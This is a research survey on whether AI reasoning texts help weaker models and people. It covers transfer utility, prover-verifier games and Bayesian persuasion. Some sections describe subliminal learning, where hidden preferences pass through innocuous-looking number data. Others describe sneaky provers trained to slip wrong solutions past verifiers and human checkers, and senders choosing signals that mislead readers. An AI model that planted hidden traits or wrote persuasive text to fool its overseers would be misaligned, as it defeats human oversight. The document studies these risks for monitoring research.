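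### Does a text that helps its author help other models?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) made the largest comparison in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 reasoning texts by running 12 open models on 7,033 problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of the American law school admission test. They then had two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from partial texts.

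To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all 12 authors had solved. They split each text into sentences and cut it after every third one. The weak model received the part before the cut, wrote up to 1,024 more tokens, and gave an answer. Roytburg and colleagues grouped the cuts by how much of the text came before them, in steps of 2%. Let μ(x) be the weak models' average accuracy after seeing the first x% of an author's texts. With n groups, the author's transfer utility is

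TU = (1/n) Σ μ(x)

Suppose there were only four cuts, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If weak models scored 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at these points, transfer utility would be 50%. If the useful part came at the end and they scored 20%, 20%, 20% and 80%, it would be 35%. Transfer utility measures accuracy, not the gain over having no text. But since every author faces the same problems, subtracting the weak models' unaided score wouldn't change the ranking.

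An author could score 80% throughout by giving away the answer in the first sentence. A second measure is meant to catch this. Let h(x) be the share of texts for which the weak model first gets the right answer at x%, leaving out texts where it never does. The measure is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

TU₂ = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log n

It is 0 if every first success comes at the same point and 1 if first successes are spread evenly through the text.

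The ranks below are for the first measure. A brevity rank of 1 means the shortest texts.

| Author | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

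GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its texts ranked eleventh for helping weak models. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. This relationship is weak and depends on how one pools the results. The 12 models' overall ranks correlate at only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

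Kimi-K2-Thinking is the clearest exception, tying for third in accuracy and ranking first in transfer utility. An accurate model can therefore still write texts that are useful to weaker readers. Length correlates more strongly with transfer utility (+0.68). Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per text, and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. Weak models seem to benefit from steps that a strong model could skip, though a person might not have the patience to read them.

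A low-ranked text can still be useful. GPT-OSS-20B ranked ninth here, but it wrote the reasoning that helped OpenThinker-7B so much with clinical calculations.

The rankings hardly depended on which weak model did the reading. Rankings from Phi and Llama had a correlation of 0.90, and those from a somewhat stronger model, OLMo-3-7B, correlated with theirs at between 0.80 and 0.96. The result also wasn't mainly due to answers being revealed early. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the parts before the answer first appeared, the new ranking still had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original. So what helps one small model usually helps another, but they did not test whether it helps people.

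Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model catches mistakes. They had Phi-3-Mini judge whether each text's conclusion was correct. On mathematics texts by authors with high transfer utility, it raised fewer false alarms and caught more of the errors. On the logic problems, where the researchers had planted the errors, it raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more of the errors. On science questions, transfer utility had no clear benefit after accounting for text length, perhaps because a small model can't check facts it hasn't learned. These correlations don't establish that training for transfer utility would improve monitoring.

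### Numbers that affect mainly a close relative

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of a text's effect depending on its reader. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model is told to love owls and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that isn't just numbers in the required format. They train a student model on the rest without giving it the instruction, and the student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

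In a version with cats, Feng, Springer and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026). A student that could change only through a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to its weights, named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its weights. A person reading the numbers would probably learn nothing about cats.

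Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model, the pretrained model from which both start, for a preference to pass between them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. The vector makes the model favour cats, and it also changes which numbers the model tends to write, in a way specific to that model. A student with the same starting weights can imitate the numbers by learning a similar vector, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, the vector for cats affects numbers differently, so learning the numbers doesn't make that model favour cats.

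In support of this, undoing the student's change along that one direction removed over half of the new preference. The shared weights act much like the key in the XOR example, except that here the numbers change the student's behaviour without improving any of its decisions.

Later experiments show that sharing a base model makes a large difference but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a student's preference for the target animal rose above that of every comparison student. With small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student had the same base, and the typical rise was 35 percentage points. When the bases had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between Pythia and another model family, OLMo, they were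 14% and 2.5 points.

The same-model advantage largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. But those probabilities contain much more information than any text the teacher generates, including the probability of each animal's name.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that one student named wolves about 50% of the time when its standard opening instruction was the same as in training, but only 13% of the time with no opening instruction, close to the original model's 9%. Their claim that the whole effect was an artefact of low-rank adapters now looks wrong, because Tang and colleagues produced it without an adapter, and Feng and colleagues found that full training can produce it given far more data. The dependence on context still limits how far a hidden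 preference would show up in normal use.

Subliminal learning is also a reason to be careful with distillation results. The 7-billion-parameter teacher and student in Cetin and colleagues' experiment shared a base model, so part of what the student learned could in principle have come from patterns that no other reader could use. The 32-billion-parameter student had a different base and still did well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the ordinary content of the explanations.

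### What the rewards select for

All of these rewards favour text that makes a correct answer more likely for some model. Rewarding only the answer requires no reader other than the model that writes the text. The rewards from Lee and colleagues and from Cetin and colleagues favour text that another model can continue or learn from, and Markovian training favours text that is enough to predict the answer without the question. None of these rewards requires the text to be understandable to a person or to show how the model actually reached its answer. They also do not reward text that would expose misconduct, since the problems are about mathematics, code and general knowledge.

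Models trained to write for other models often still produce readable text because they learned habits from human writing. Viteri and colleagues reinforce these habits by penalising reasoning that the original model would have been unlikely to produce, which discourages private codes. The penalty preserves whatever readability the original model had, but it doesn't measure whether anyone benefits from that readability.

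Training can make a model's text better for other readers without much loss of accuracy. When Yu and colleagues added sufficiency for GPT-4o-mini to the reward, the texts became more sufficient and had more influence on the answers of the model that wrote them, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gains remained when they removed restatements of the question, so the gains didn't come only from copying the question into the text. On eight tasks with especially poor reasoning, training on only 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before the usual reinforcement learning raised sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65.

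These improvements depended on someone choosing to reward or demonstrate them. Roytburg and colleagues tested three existing reward models, which score text for use in training, and found that their scores for correct solutions were nearly unrelated to transfer utility. Prover–verifier games reward text that a weaker model can check, and other methods reward human approval. To select directly for text that informs people, a developer would have to base the reward on people's decisions, or on the decisions of a stand-in model that has been tested against people's.

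## Do reasoning texts that help models also help people?

Reasoning texts that help models sometimes help people too. In one experiment, solutions written for a small model to check also became easier for people to check. In another, people gave their lowest ratings to the reasoning that worked best for training models. The experiments measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

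A text has training value if readers who learn from it do better on new problems, and reading value if it helps a reader with the problem at hand. Perceived clarity is how easy readers say the text is to follow. Insight into the process is how well readers can tell what shaped the model's output.

### Long reasoning trains models well and tires people

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) uses questions about events that overlap in time. Each question comes with a list of facts about a person. One asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while Hasratyan worked for Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where Hasratyan worked from 1964 to 1975, according to another fact on the list.

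The team trained four small Llama and Qwen models to write some reasoning and then the answer. They compared four kinds of reasoning text:

- DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, from questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's reasoning and answer
- short texts assembled by a program, which name the type of overlap and then quote the fact that answers the question

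On 950 new questions, three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B, did best after training on R1's reasoning. Training on the program's texts gave the worst results.

The team then recruited 100 people online and showed each person five examples of one kind of text, so 25 people rated each kind. The scores below are out of five, and higher is better in the first two rows but worse in the last three.

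| | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Program's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped me understand why the model reached its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's reasoning scored above the middle of the scale for clarity, so participants could follow much of it, but they found it exhausting, probably because of its length. A question like the one about Hasratyan needs almost no reasoning once someone has spotted the right fact, yet R1 writes at length even about simple problems. A model trained on R1's reasoning also learns to write more before it answers, which lets it do more computation, so the extra length could help the model even though it tires people.

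The team's second paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, concludes that developers should use reasoning text only to improve models and should write explanations for people separately. The ratings don't fully support that advice. People preferred the shorter texts, but they had no decision to make, so nobody knows which text would have helped them most. People might welcome the extra steps on a problem they find hard.

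### Wrong reasoning can train a model too

The same team also tested whether the reasoning has to be correct. They had the program write texts that named the wrong type of overlap and quoted the wrong fact, always followed by the right answer. The table gives accuracy on the questions about overlapping events.

| Model | Trained on answers only | With correct reasoning | With wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
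| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The two smaller models did better when trained on wrong reasoning than on correct reasoning. After training on wrong reasoning, the smallest model wrote that it needed the fact about Hasratyan's job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". A reader who believed its reasoning would have learned the right answer but been misled about where it came from.

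The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since correct reasoning worked better for the larger Llama model, and for both small models on a set of real search queries. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the small models learned the layout of the texts and ignored their meaning. They also conclude that the accuracy of a model's reasoning is independent of the accuracy of its answer, but their statistical test only failed to detect a link, and it came fairly close for one of the two models.

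Participants gave the program's texts 4.86 out of five for helping them understand why the model reached its answer. But the program had built those texts from the relevant facts, not from any model's reasoning. High ratings therefore don't show that people gained insight into how a model reached its answer.

### People misjudge which sentences mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested insight directly. They collected reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school mathematics problems and split it into sentences. To find out whether an earlier sentence c influenced a later sentence t, they deleted c, kept everything else before t, and had the model write t again. In symbols, with q for the question and M for the model, c influenced t if

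M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≠ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without c)

where "≠" means that the two versions of sentence t differ in meaning. Another language model scored their similarity from 0 to 10. The team counted scores of 2 or less as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and left out anything in between. The models always chose their most likely next word, so random variation could not cause a change.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Every question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence.

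Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With this many answers the difference is probably real, but it is tiny. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific background did no better than others, nor did people who used AI often. Taking longer over a question didn't help.

Pooling the participants' answers did not help either. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Participants scored 38% on R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have shared some assumptions about how reasoning works that were wrong for Qwen.

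One example shows how hard the test is. The problem is to find how far James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four options, the correct one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model instead starts by working out what to find. Many readers would choose the option that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. But the model still writes the target sentence when the restatement is removed, since the 60 metres also appear in the problem.

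The test measures only what the model would have written next if one sentence had been missing. A reader who chose the restatement would have been right that the target depends on knowing the length of a sprint, but when the same fact appears twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, and then neither counts as an influence. The low scores therefore show that people can't reliably tell from the text how the model produced it, but they don't show that people misunderstood the mathematics or missed a mistake. Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should investigate such texts rather than take them at face value as explanations.

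*Legibility is Not Interpretability* suggests that the wording of a reasoning step rarely reveals whether the step mattered. If so, a model that only reads the text will also struggle to tell which steps mattered, and people may not be unusually bad at it.

### Sharing a text makes models agree, even on wrong answers

In addition to accuracy, Pal and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer. On the clinical calculations described at the start of this report, giving five models the same reasoning text raised agreement from 25% to 66%. On a second task, inferring the instruction that connects a set of inputs and outputs, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

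Much of the agreement on the calculations was on wrong answers. With shared reasoning, the models' average accuracy was never above about 40%, and two models can't both be right more often than they are right on average. So at least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must come from pairs that gave the same wrong answer. Reasoning from a weaker model can also make a stronger model less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning, but only 26% with OpenThinker-7B's.

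Fifteen researchers rated reasoning from four sources. Two were single models. For the other two, a pair of models proposed each sentence, and a third model chose the candidate it found least surprising. The table compares the ratings with the accuracy of models that read the same texts. Nemotron, with 1.5 billion parameters, is the smallest of the five models.

| Source of the reasoning | Nemotron's accuracy | OpenThinker-7B's accuracy | Average of five models | Researchers' ratings |
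|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26% | 44% | 39% | Lower |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 31% | 40% | 38% | Higher |
| QwQ and DAPO, chosen by GPT-OSS | 39% | 37% | 40% | Higher, and ranked best overall |
| QwQ and GPT-OSS, chosen by DAPO | 28% | 37% | 38% | Lower |

Pal and colleagues report that texts which produced more agreement between models also got higher ratings from people, and that accuracy predicted the ratings less well. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since there are only four sources to compare. Their average accuracies are almost the same, so accuracy could hardly have predicted the ratings.

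Of the two small readers, OpenThinker-7B did best with GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, which people found harder to follow, while Nemotron did best with the source that people ranked first. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Still, a developer who had tested only on OpenThinker-7B might have picked a text that people disliked.

Agreement is also a risky target. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a small DeepSeek model on these calculations. Agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%. The team also warns that models may share a bias towards certain kinds of explanation, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about people, who lack the bias.

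### Writing for a weaker checker

Those researchers only rated the texts. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead had contractors decide whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, with 45 seconds for each.

They began with a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written mathematics. Contractors could reliably tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The team then trained the model with a reward for correct answers alone. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

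The alternative was to train the model, called the prover, against a much smaller model, called the verifier. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
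2. The prover learns by reinforcement to earn high scores from this verifier in both roles.
3. A new round begins from the original models, with the latest prover's solutions added to the verifier's examples.

The reward in the second step depends on how far a solution scores above the average of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
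|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct or wrong, at or below average | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier gets −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. It would get the full reward if only correctness counted. The sneaky prover learns to fake superficial signs of quality, and the next verifier trains on those fakes, which stops it from relying on such signs.

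Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The training therefore improved the model's mathematics while preserving the clarity it had learned from human writing, but did not make its solutions clearer than they were at the start.

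The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tries to avoid it by training two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, a "translator", then learns to rewrite the solutions in a form that less capable systems can check.

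Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar, partly because they worried that pressure on a model's own reasoning text could teach the model to hide its intentions. But a translation can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it.

The verifier's size also mattered. The method behaved similarly when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the provers were weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were poorly legible and the verifier did not get harder to fool. The team suspects that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they can't rule out poor tuning. So a model standing in for people should probably be much weaker than the model writing the text, but still strong enough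 to check it.

The sneaky prover also seems to have become better at fooling people. In later rounds, contractors caught fewer of its mistakes, which had become small and isolated, such as one wrong equation in an otherwise sound solution. The team warns that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Another pilot with similar flaws tested a prover that had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. Contractors did not get significantly better at judging its solutions. If that result is right, developers can't just reward whatever a weak model finds convincing. They also need to know whether each solution is correct, which is easy to check in school mathematics but hard in many other fields.

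### Choosing what to teach

Two other studies chose explanations based on whether another network could learn from them. The explanations were highlights and chess positions rather than reasoning texts, but both studies later involved people.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, wanted to explain how a classifier judges whether a film review is positive. Their explainer highlights the words that matter. A student network learns to imitate both the classifier's verdicts and the highlights, then has to predict the classifier's verdicts on new reviews without any highlights. With θ for the student's settings and φ for the explainer's, the method looks for

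θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises (error on verdicts + β × error on highlights)

φ* = the φ that minimises the error on new reviews of a student with settings θ*(φ)

The second line of work rewards highlights for how well they help students learn to match a classifier. With 500 reviews to learn from, students matched the classifier 81.7% of the time without highlights, 84.8% with the best of five standard highlighting methods, and 91.5% with the optimised highlights.

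Although people had no part in this training, the optimised highlights looked more like human explanations than the standard ones did. When compared with words that people had marked as reasons for a verdict, they scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best standard method scored 0.68. In a similar test with images, three volunteers ranked the optimised highlights first for resembling how they would explain the same decision. On machine translation, the optimised highlights were only about as human-like as the best standard method.

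Fernandes and colleagues mention failures in some earlier attempts to optimise highlights, where explainers learned to select only punctuation or very common words as a code for the classifier's verdict. In those systems the student saw the highlights when making its prediction. In *Learning to Scaffold* it doesn't, so a code for one review's verdict doesn't help it predict the next. The explainer for film reviews also had only 48 adjustable settings, which left little room to invent a code, whereas a model that writes free text has far more.

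*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) went further and measured what people learned. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. The team looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't.

They represented an idea as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity at the same move in the better and worse lines, they looked for the simplest v that satisfies

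v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move

so that the idea is at least as present in the better line throughout. "Simplest" here means that the absolute values of v's entries have the smallest possible sum, which leaves most of the entries at zero. For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many such directions would mean nothing to anyone, so the team applied two filters. They kept an idea only if examples of it helped another AI agent that didn't yet know the idea improve faster at positions of that kind, and only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. They then turned the remaining ideas into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

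In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and starts to regroup slowly on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in positions like this, the grandmasters found its moves more often than before.

This is the most direct evidence that people can learn something from what a network has learned, even on a task where the network outperforms them all. But four grandmasters are a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with the puzzles. They also saw only ideas that had passed the filters. Testing whether an idea's value to another network predicts its value to people would require teaching people the rejected ideas too.

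### How much of the conflict remains

| Study | What it measured in models | What it measured in people | Did the two go together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhambri and colleagues | Training value | Perceived clarity | No |
| Levy and colleagues | Nothing comparable | Insight into the process | No comparison |
| Pal and colleagues | Reading value and agreement | Perceived clarity | Agreement did, across four sources |
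| Kirchner and colleagues | Reading value | Reading value | Yes |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Training value | Resemblance to human explanations | Mostly |
| Schut and colleagues | Training value | Training value | Yes, for ideas that passed the filters |

Some of the conflict disappears because the two groups did different tasks. The contractors checked solutions, while the participants guessed which sentences were influential, and people can succeed at one task and fail at the other. A teacher can mark a pupil's proof without knowing how the pupil thought of it. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction when they count a solution as legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, however the model arrived at it.

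Differences in measurement don't fully explain the conflicting findings, though. Fernandes and colleagues and Bhambri and colleagues both compared training value for models with people's opinions, and got opposite results. One difference between highlights and reasoning texts is that highlights all have the same format, so a better highlight takes no longer to read. But reasoning texts can become more useful to a model by getting longer, as the results on transfer utility suggest.

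The texts also differed in purpose. Rewards for correct answers shaped both DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and the solutions OpenAI's prover wrote before the verifier was introduced, and people found both hard to follow. The studies where both models and people benefited all selected explanations for a reader that was weaker than the author or had not yet learned the material. This difference in purpose fits most of the results better than the idea that models and people need different texts. But the pattern comes from a handful of small studies that differ in many other ways, and it could easily not hold on harder tasks.

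More recent work has not settled the matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, separates faithfulness, plausibility (whether an explanation seems clear and convincing) and utility (whether it helps people reach a goal). In its human studies, people rated explanations written in ordinary language, and in a fact-checking study they used evidence and explanations to decide whether a model's verdict was right. They generally considered the evidence more reliable than the explanations.

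For chain-of-thought reasoning, however, Sun uses automatic measures of faithfulness and a manual analysis of the texts, and does not test whether the texts help anyone decide. Training a model to improve on one faithfulness measure did not consistently improve the others, and some of the improvements made little visible difference to the text. So even a developer who only wants insight into the reasoning process must choose among several competing measures to train for.

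A direct comparison would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give clinicians the patient notes from MedCalc-Bench, show a random half of the clinicians GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning as well, and compare how many in each group get the right value. If the reasoning group's accuracy was 26 percentage points higher, matching OpenThinker-7B's gain, about 50 independent answers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

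## What can a sender gain when its readers differ?

A sender with a stake in the reader's decision can choose a signal that fully informs one reader and leaves another no better off. Training that rewards a model for how its readers react can select such a signal without anyone intending it. Bayesian persuasion is the theory of how a sender should choose a signal to influence a reader who knows what the sender is doing.

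### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009; journal version 2011) introduced the standard example. A judge must convict or acquit each defendant, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge earns a point for each correct verdict, and the prosecutor earns a point for each conviction. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but the law requires a full and truthful report of the results. The judge knows how the investigation works.

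Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. A "guilty" report then arrives in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty. The judge is willing to convict at a 50% probability of guilt, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

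The judge is right about all of the 40% of defendants who go free and half of the 60% who are convicted, so 70% of the verdicts are correct, the same as with no report. The value of information is therefore zero, even though the reports carry 0.28 bits about guilt, as many as the 80% message that was worth 0.3 points to its reader.

The prosecutor can't improve on this. If a "guilty" report left the judge more than 50% sure, there would be room to include more innocent people. If any guilty defendant went free, moving that person into the "guilty" group would make the group more convincing. As long as the judge convicts everyone who is guilty,

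share convicted + share of correct verdicts = 1.3

because each innocent person convicted adds to the prosecutor's total and subtracts from the judge's.

The example depends on the prosecutor committing to how the reports will work before seeing any results. A prosecutor who could write anything afterwards would always write "guilty", and the judge would ignore the reports. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) makes the point that, without commitment, prosecutors who mainly want convictions can't credibly tell a judge anything useful.

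### Finding the best signal on a graph

A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is flat at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and flat at 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. Any signal splits the prior of 0.3 into posteriors that average to 0.3. If there are two posteriors, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at a belief of 0.3, of the straight line between their points on the graph.

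The best signal uses the highest such line. To find it, stretch a string over the top of the graph. Mathematicians call the resulting curve the graph's concavification, the lowest curve that stays on or above the graph and never bends upwards. Here the string rises straight from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, and is level after that:

best payoff at prior p = min(1, 2p)

The sloping line's height is 0.6 at a belief of 0.3. Its ends are at 0 and 0.5, the two beliefs that the reports should produce. These beliefs average to 0.3 only if the judge reaches 0.5 in 60% of cases.

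The sender's gain is the gap between the string and the graph. If the graph only bends downwards, the string lies on it and the sender should reveal nothing. If it only bends upwards, the sender should reveal everything. If it is a straight line, no signal makes any difference, because the reader's average belief can't move. The prosecutor gains because the graph is flat around 0.3, where the judge would acquit anyway, so bad news does the prosecutor no harm and good news sometimes changes the verdict.

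### Two wordings for "guilty"

An auditor could also decide the same cases for practice, with the same payoffs as the judge. The prosecutor's office has two phrases for reporting guilt. The auditor knows how the office uses each one, but the judge doesn't and so treats them as the same.

| Report | How often it arrives | Defendant | Auditor's verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Innocent" | 40% | Innocent | Acquit | Acquit |
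| "The evidence shows guilt" | 30% | Guilty | Convict | Convict |
| "The evidence points to guilt" | 30% | Innocent | Acquit | Convict |

The auditor is always right. The judge still convicts 60% of defendants and is right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as with no reports.

The judge's signal is a garbling of the auditor's. The noise rule replaces both phrases with "guilty" and leaves "innocent" unchanged. The auditor therefore does at least as well as the judge in every decision problem, but Blackwell's theorem doesn't limit how much worse the judge can do.

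Suppose a regulator tests the reports on the auditor, who scores 100%. The auditor would also score 100% on reports from an honest office that used both phrases only for guilty defendants. Those reports would raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the current ones don't raise it at all, so the test can't distinguish between them. Testing on the judge would be more useful, because a Bayesian auditor is guaranteed to score at least as well as the judge.

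The judge in this example knows that half of the "guilty" reports are wrong, but a judge who heard about the auditor's perfect score might take either phrase as proof of guilt. The office could then write "points to guilt" about every innocent defendant. The auditor would still be right every time, but the judge would convict everyone and be right only 30% of the time, compared with 70% with no reports. A Bayesian judge who knows how the reports work would always be right at least 70% of the time.

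The auditor's knowledge of the two phrases works like the key in the XOR example, so with reasoning texts, the auditor could be a model and the judge a person.

### Readers who weigh evidence differently

Readers can differ in their priors as well as in what they can decode. Suppose an entrepreneur is paid in proportion to an investor's confidence that a product works. The entrepreneur's payoff graph is a straight line, so no signal would help if the two shared a prior. If the entrepreneur thinks the product has a 70% chance of working and the investor thinks 30%, the entrepreneur expects a decisive public test to raise the investor's belief to 70% on average. The investor expects no change on average, but learns for certain whether the product works. If the entrepreneur were the more pessimistic of the two, no signal would help in this two-state case. For richer settings, *Bayesian Persuasion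 with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives conditions under which the sender gains for almost every pair of priors, even where a shared prior would leave nothing to gain.

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the string method to many readers who don't follow Bayes' rule. The method works whenever the reader's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior. For each correct posterior, the sender plots the payoff that the reader's distorted belief would produce, then stretches the string over that graph instead. The table applies the method to the prosecutor, who chooses the best investigation for each kind of judge.

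| How far the judge moves from the prior | Correct probability of guilt needed to convict | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far as Bayes' rule requires | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Half as far | 70% | 43% | 87% |
| One and a half times as far | 43% | 69% | 61% |
| Not at all | Never convicts | 0% | 70% |
| Wherever the prosecutor suggests | None | 100% | 30% |

The judge who moves half as far does much better than the Bayesian one, because the prosecutor has to supply stronger evidence. In Whitmeyer's example, where the signals were fixed regardless of the reader, the same habit cost the reader money. A judge who moved only two-sevenths as far would convict only on conclusive evidence, so the prosecutor would reveal everything and every verdict would be right. A judge who moved any less would never convict, and accuracy would drop back to 70%.

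De Clippel and Zhang find something similar for a firm selling to a customer, who may do better on average with a bias against the product. They also prove that if two readers' distortions are both reversible, neither distortion is better for the sender under every possible set of payoffs.

A reader may also mistake one message for another, which is a different problem from overreacting to it. Mengxi Sun (2024) studies such readers in *Misinterpreted Persuasion*. If the judge mistakes a tenth of "guilty" reports for "innocent" ones and allows for this, convictions fall to 54%, but the judge is still right 70% of the time, so only the prosecutor is worse off. If the judge instead mistakes a tenth of "innocent" reports for "guilty" ones and doesn't realise it, convictions rise to 64% and correct verdicts fall to 66%. The string method fails for readers like these because what they believe after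 one message depends on which other messages they might have mistaken for it.

Reading also takes effort, which can work in the reader's favour. The Bayesian judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's reports, and wouldn't read them if reading took any effort. If that effort were equivalent to losing 0.05 points, the prosecutor would have to raise the judge's accuracy to 75%, which would reduce convictions to 55%. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, analyses a more general case, in which readers differ in how much effort attention takes and how much they stand to gain. The sender's best signal often reports low values exactly and groups high ones together, like a product rating that shows exact scores up to 60 but only "above 60" for the rest. A signal of this kind reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none.

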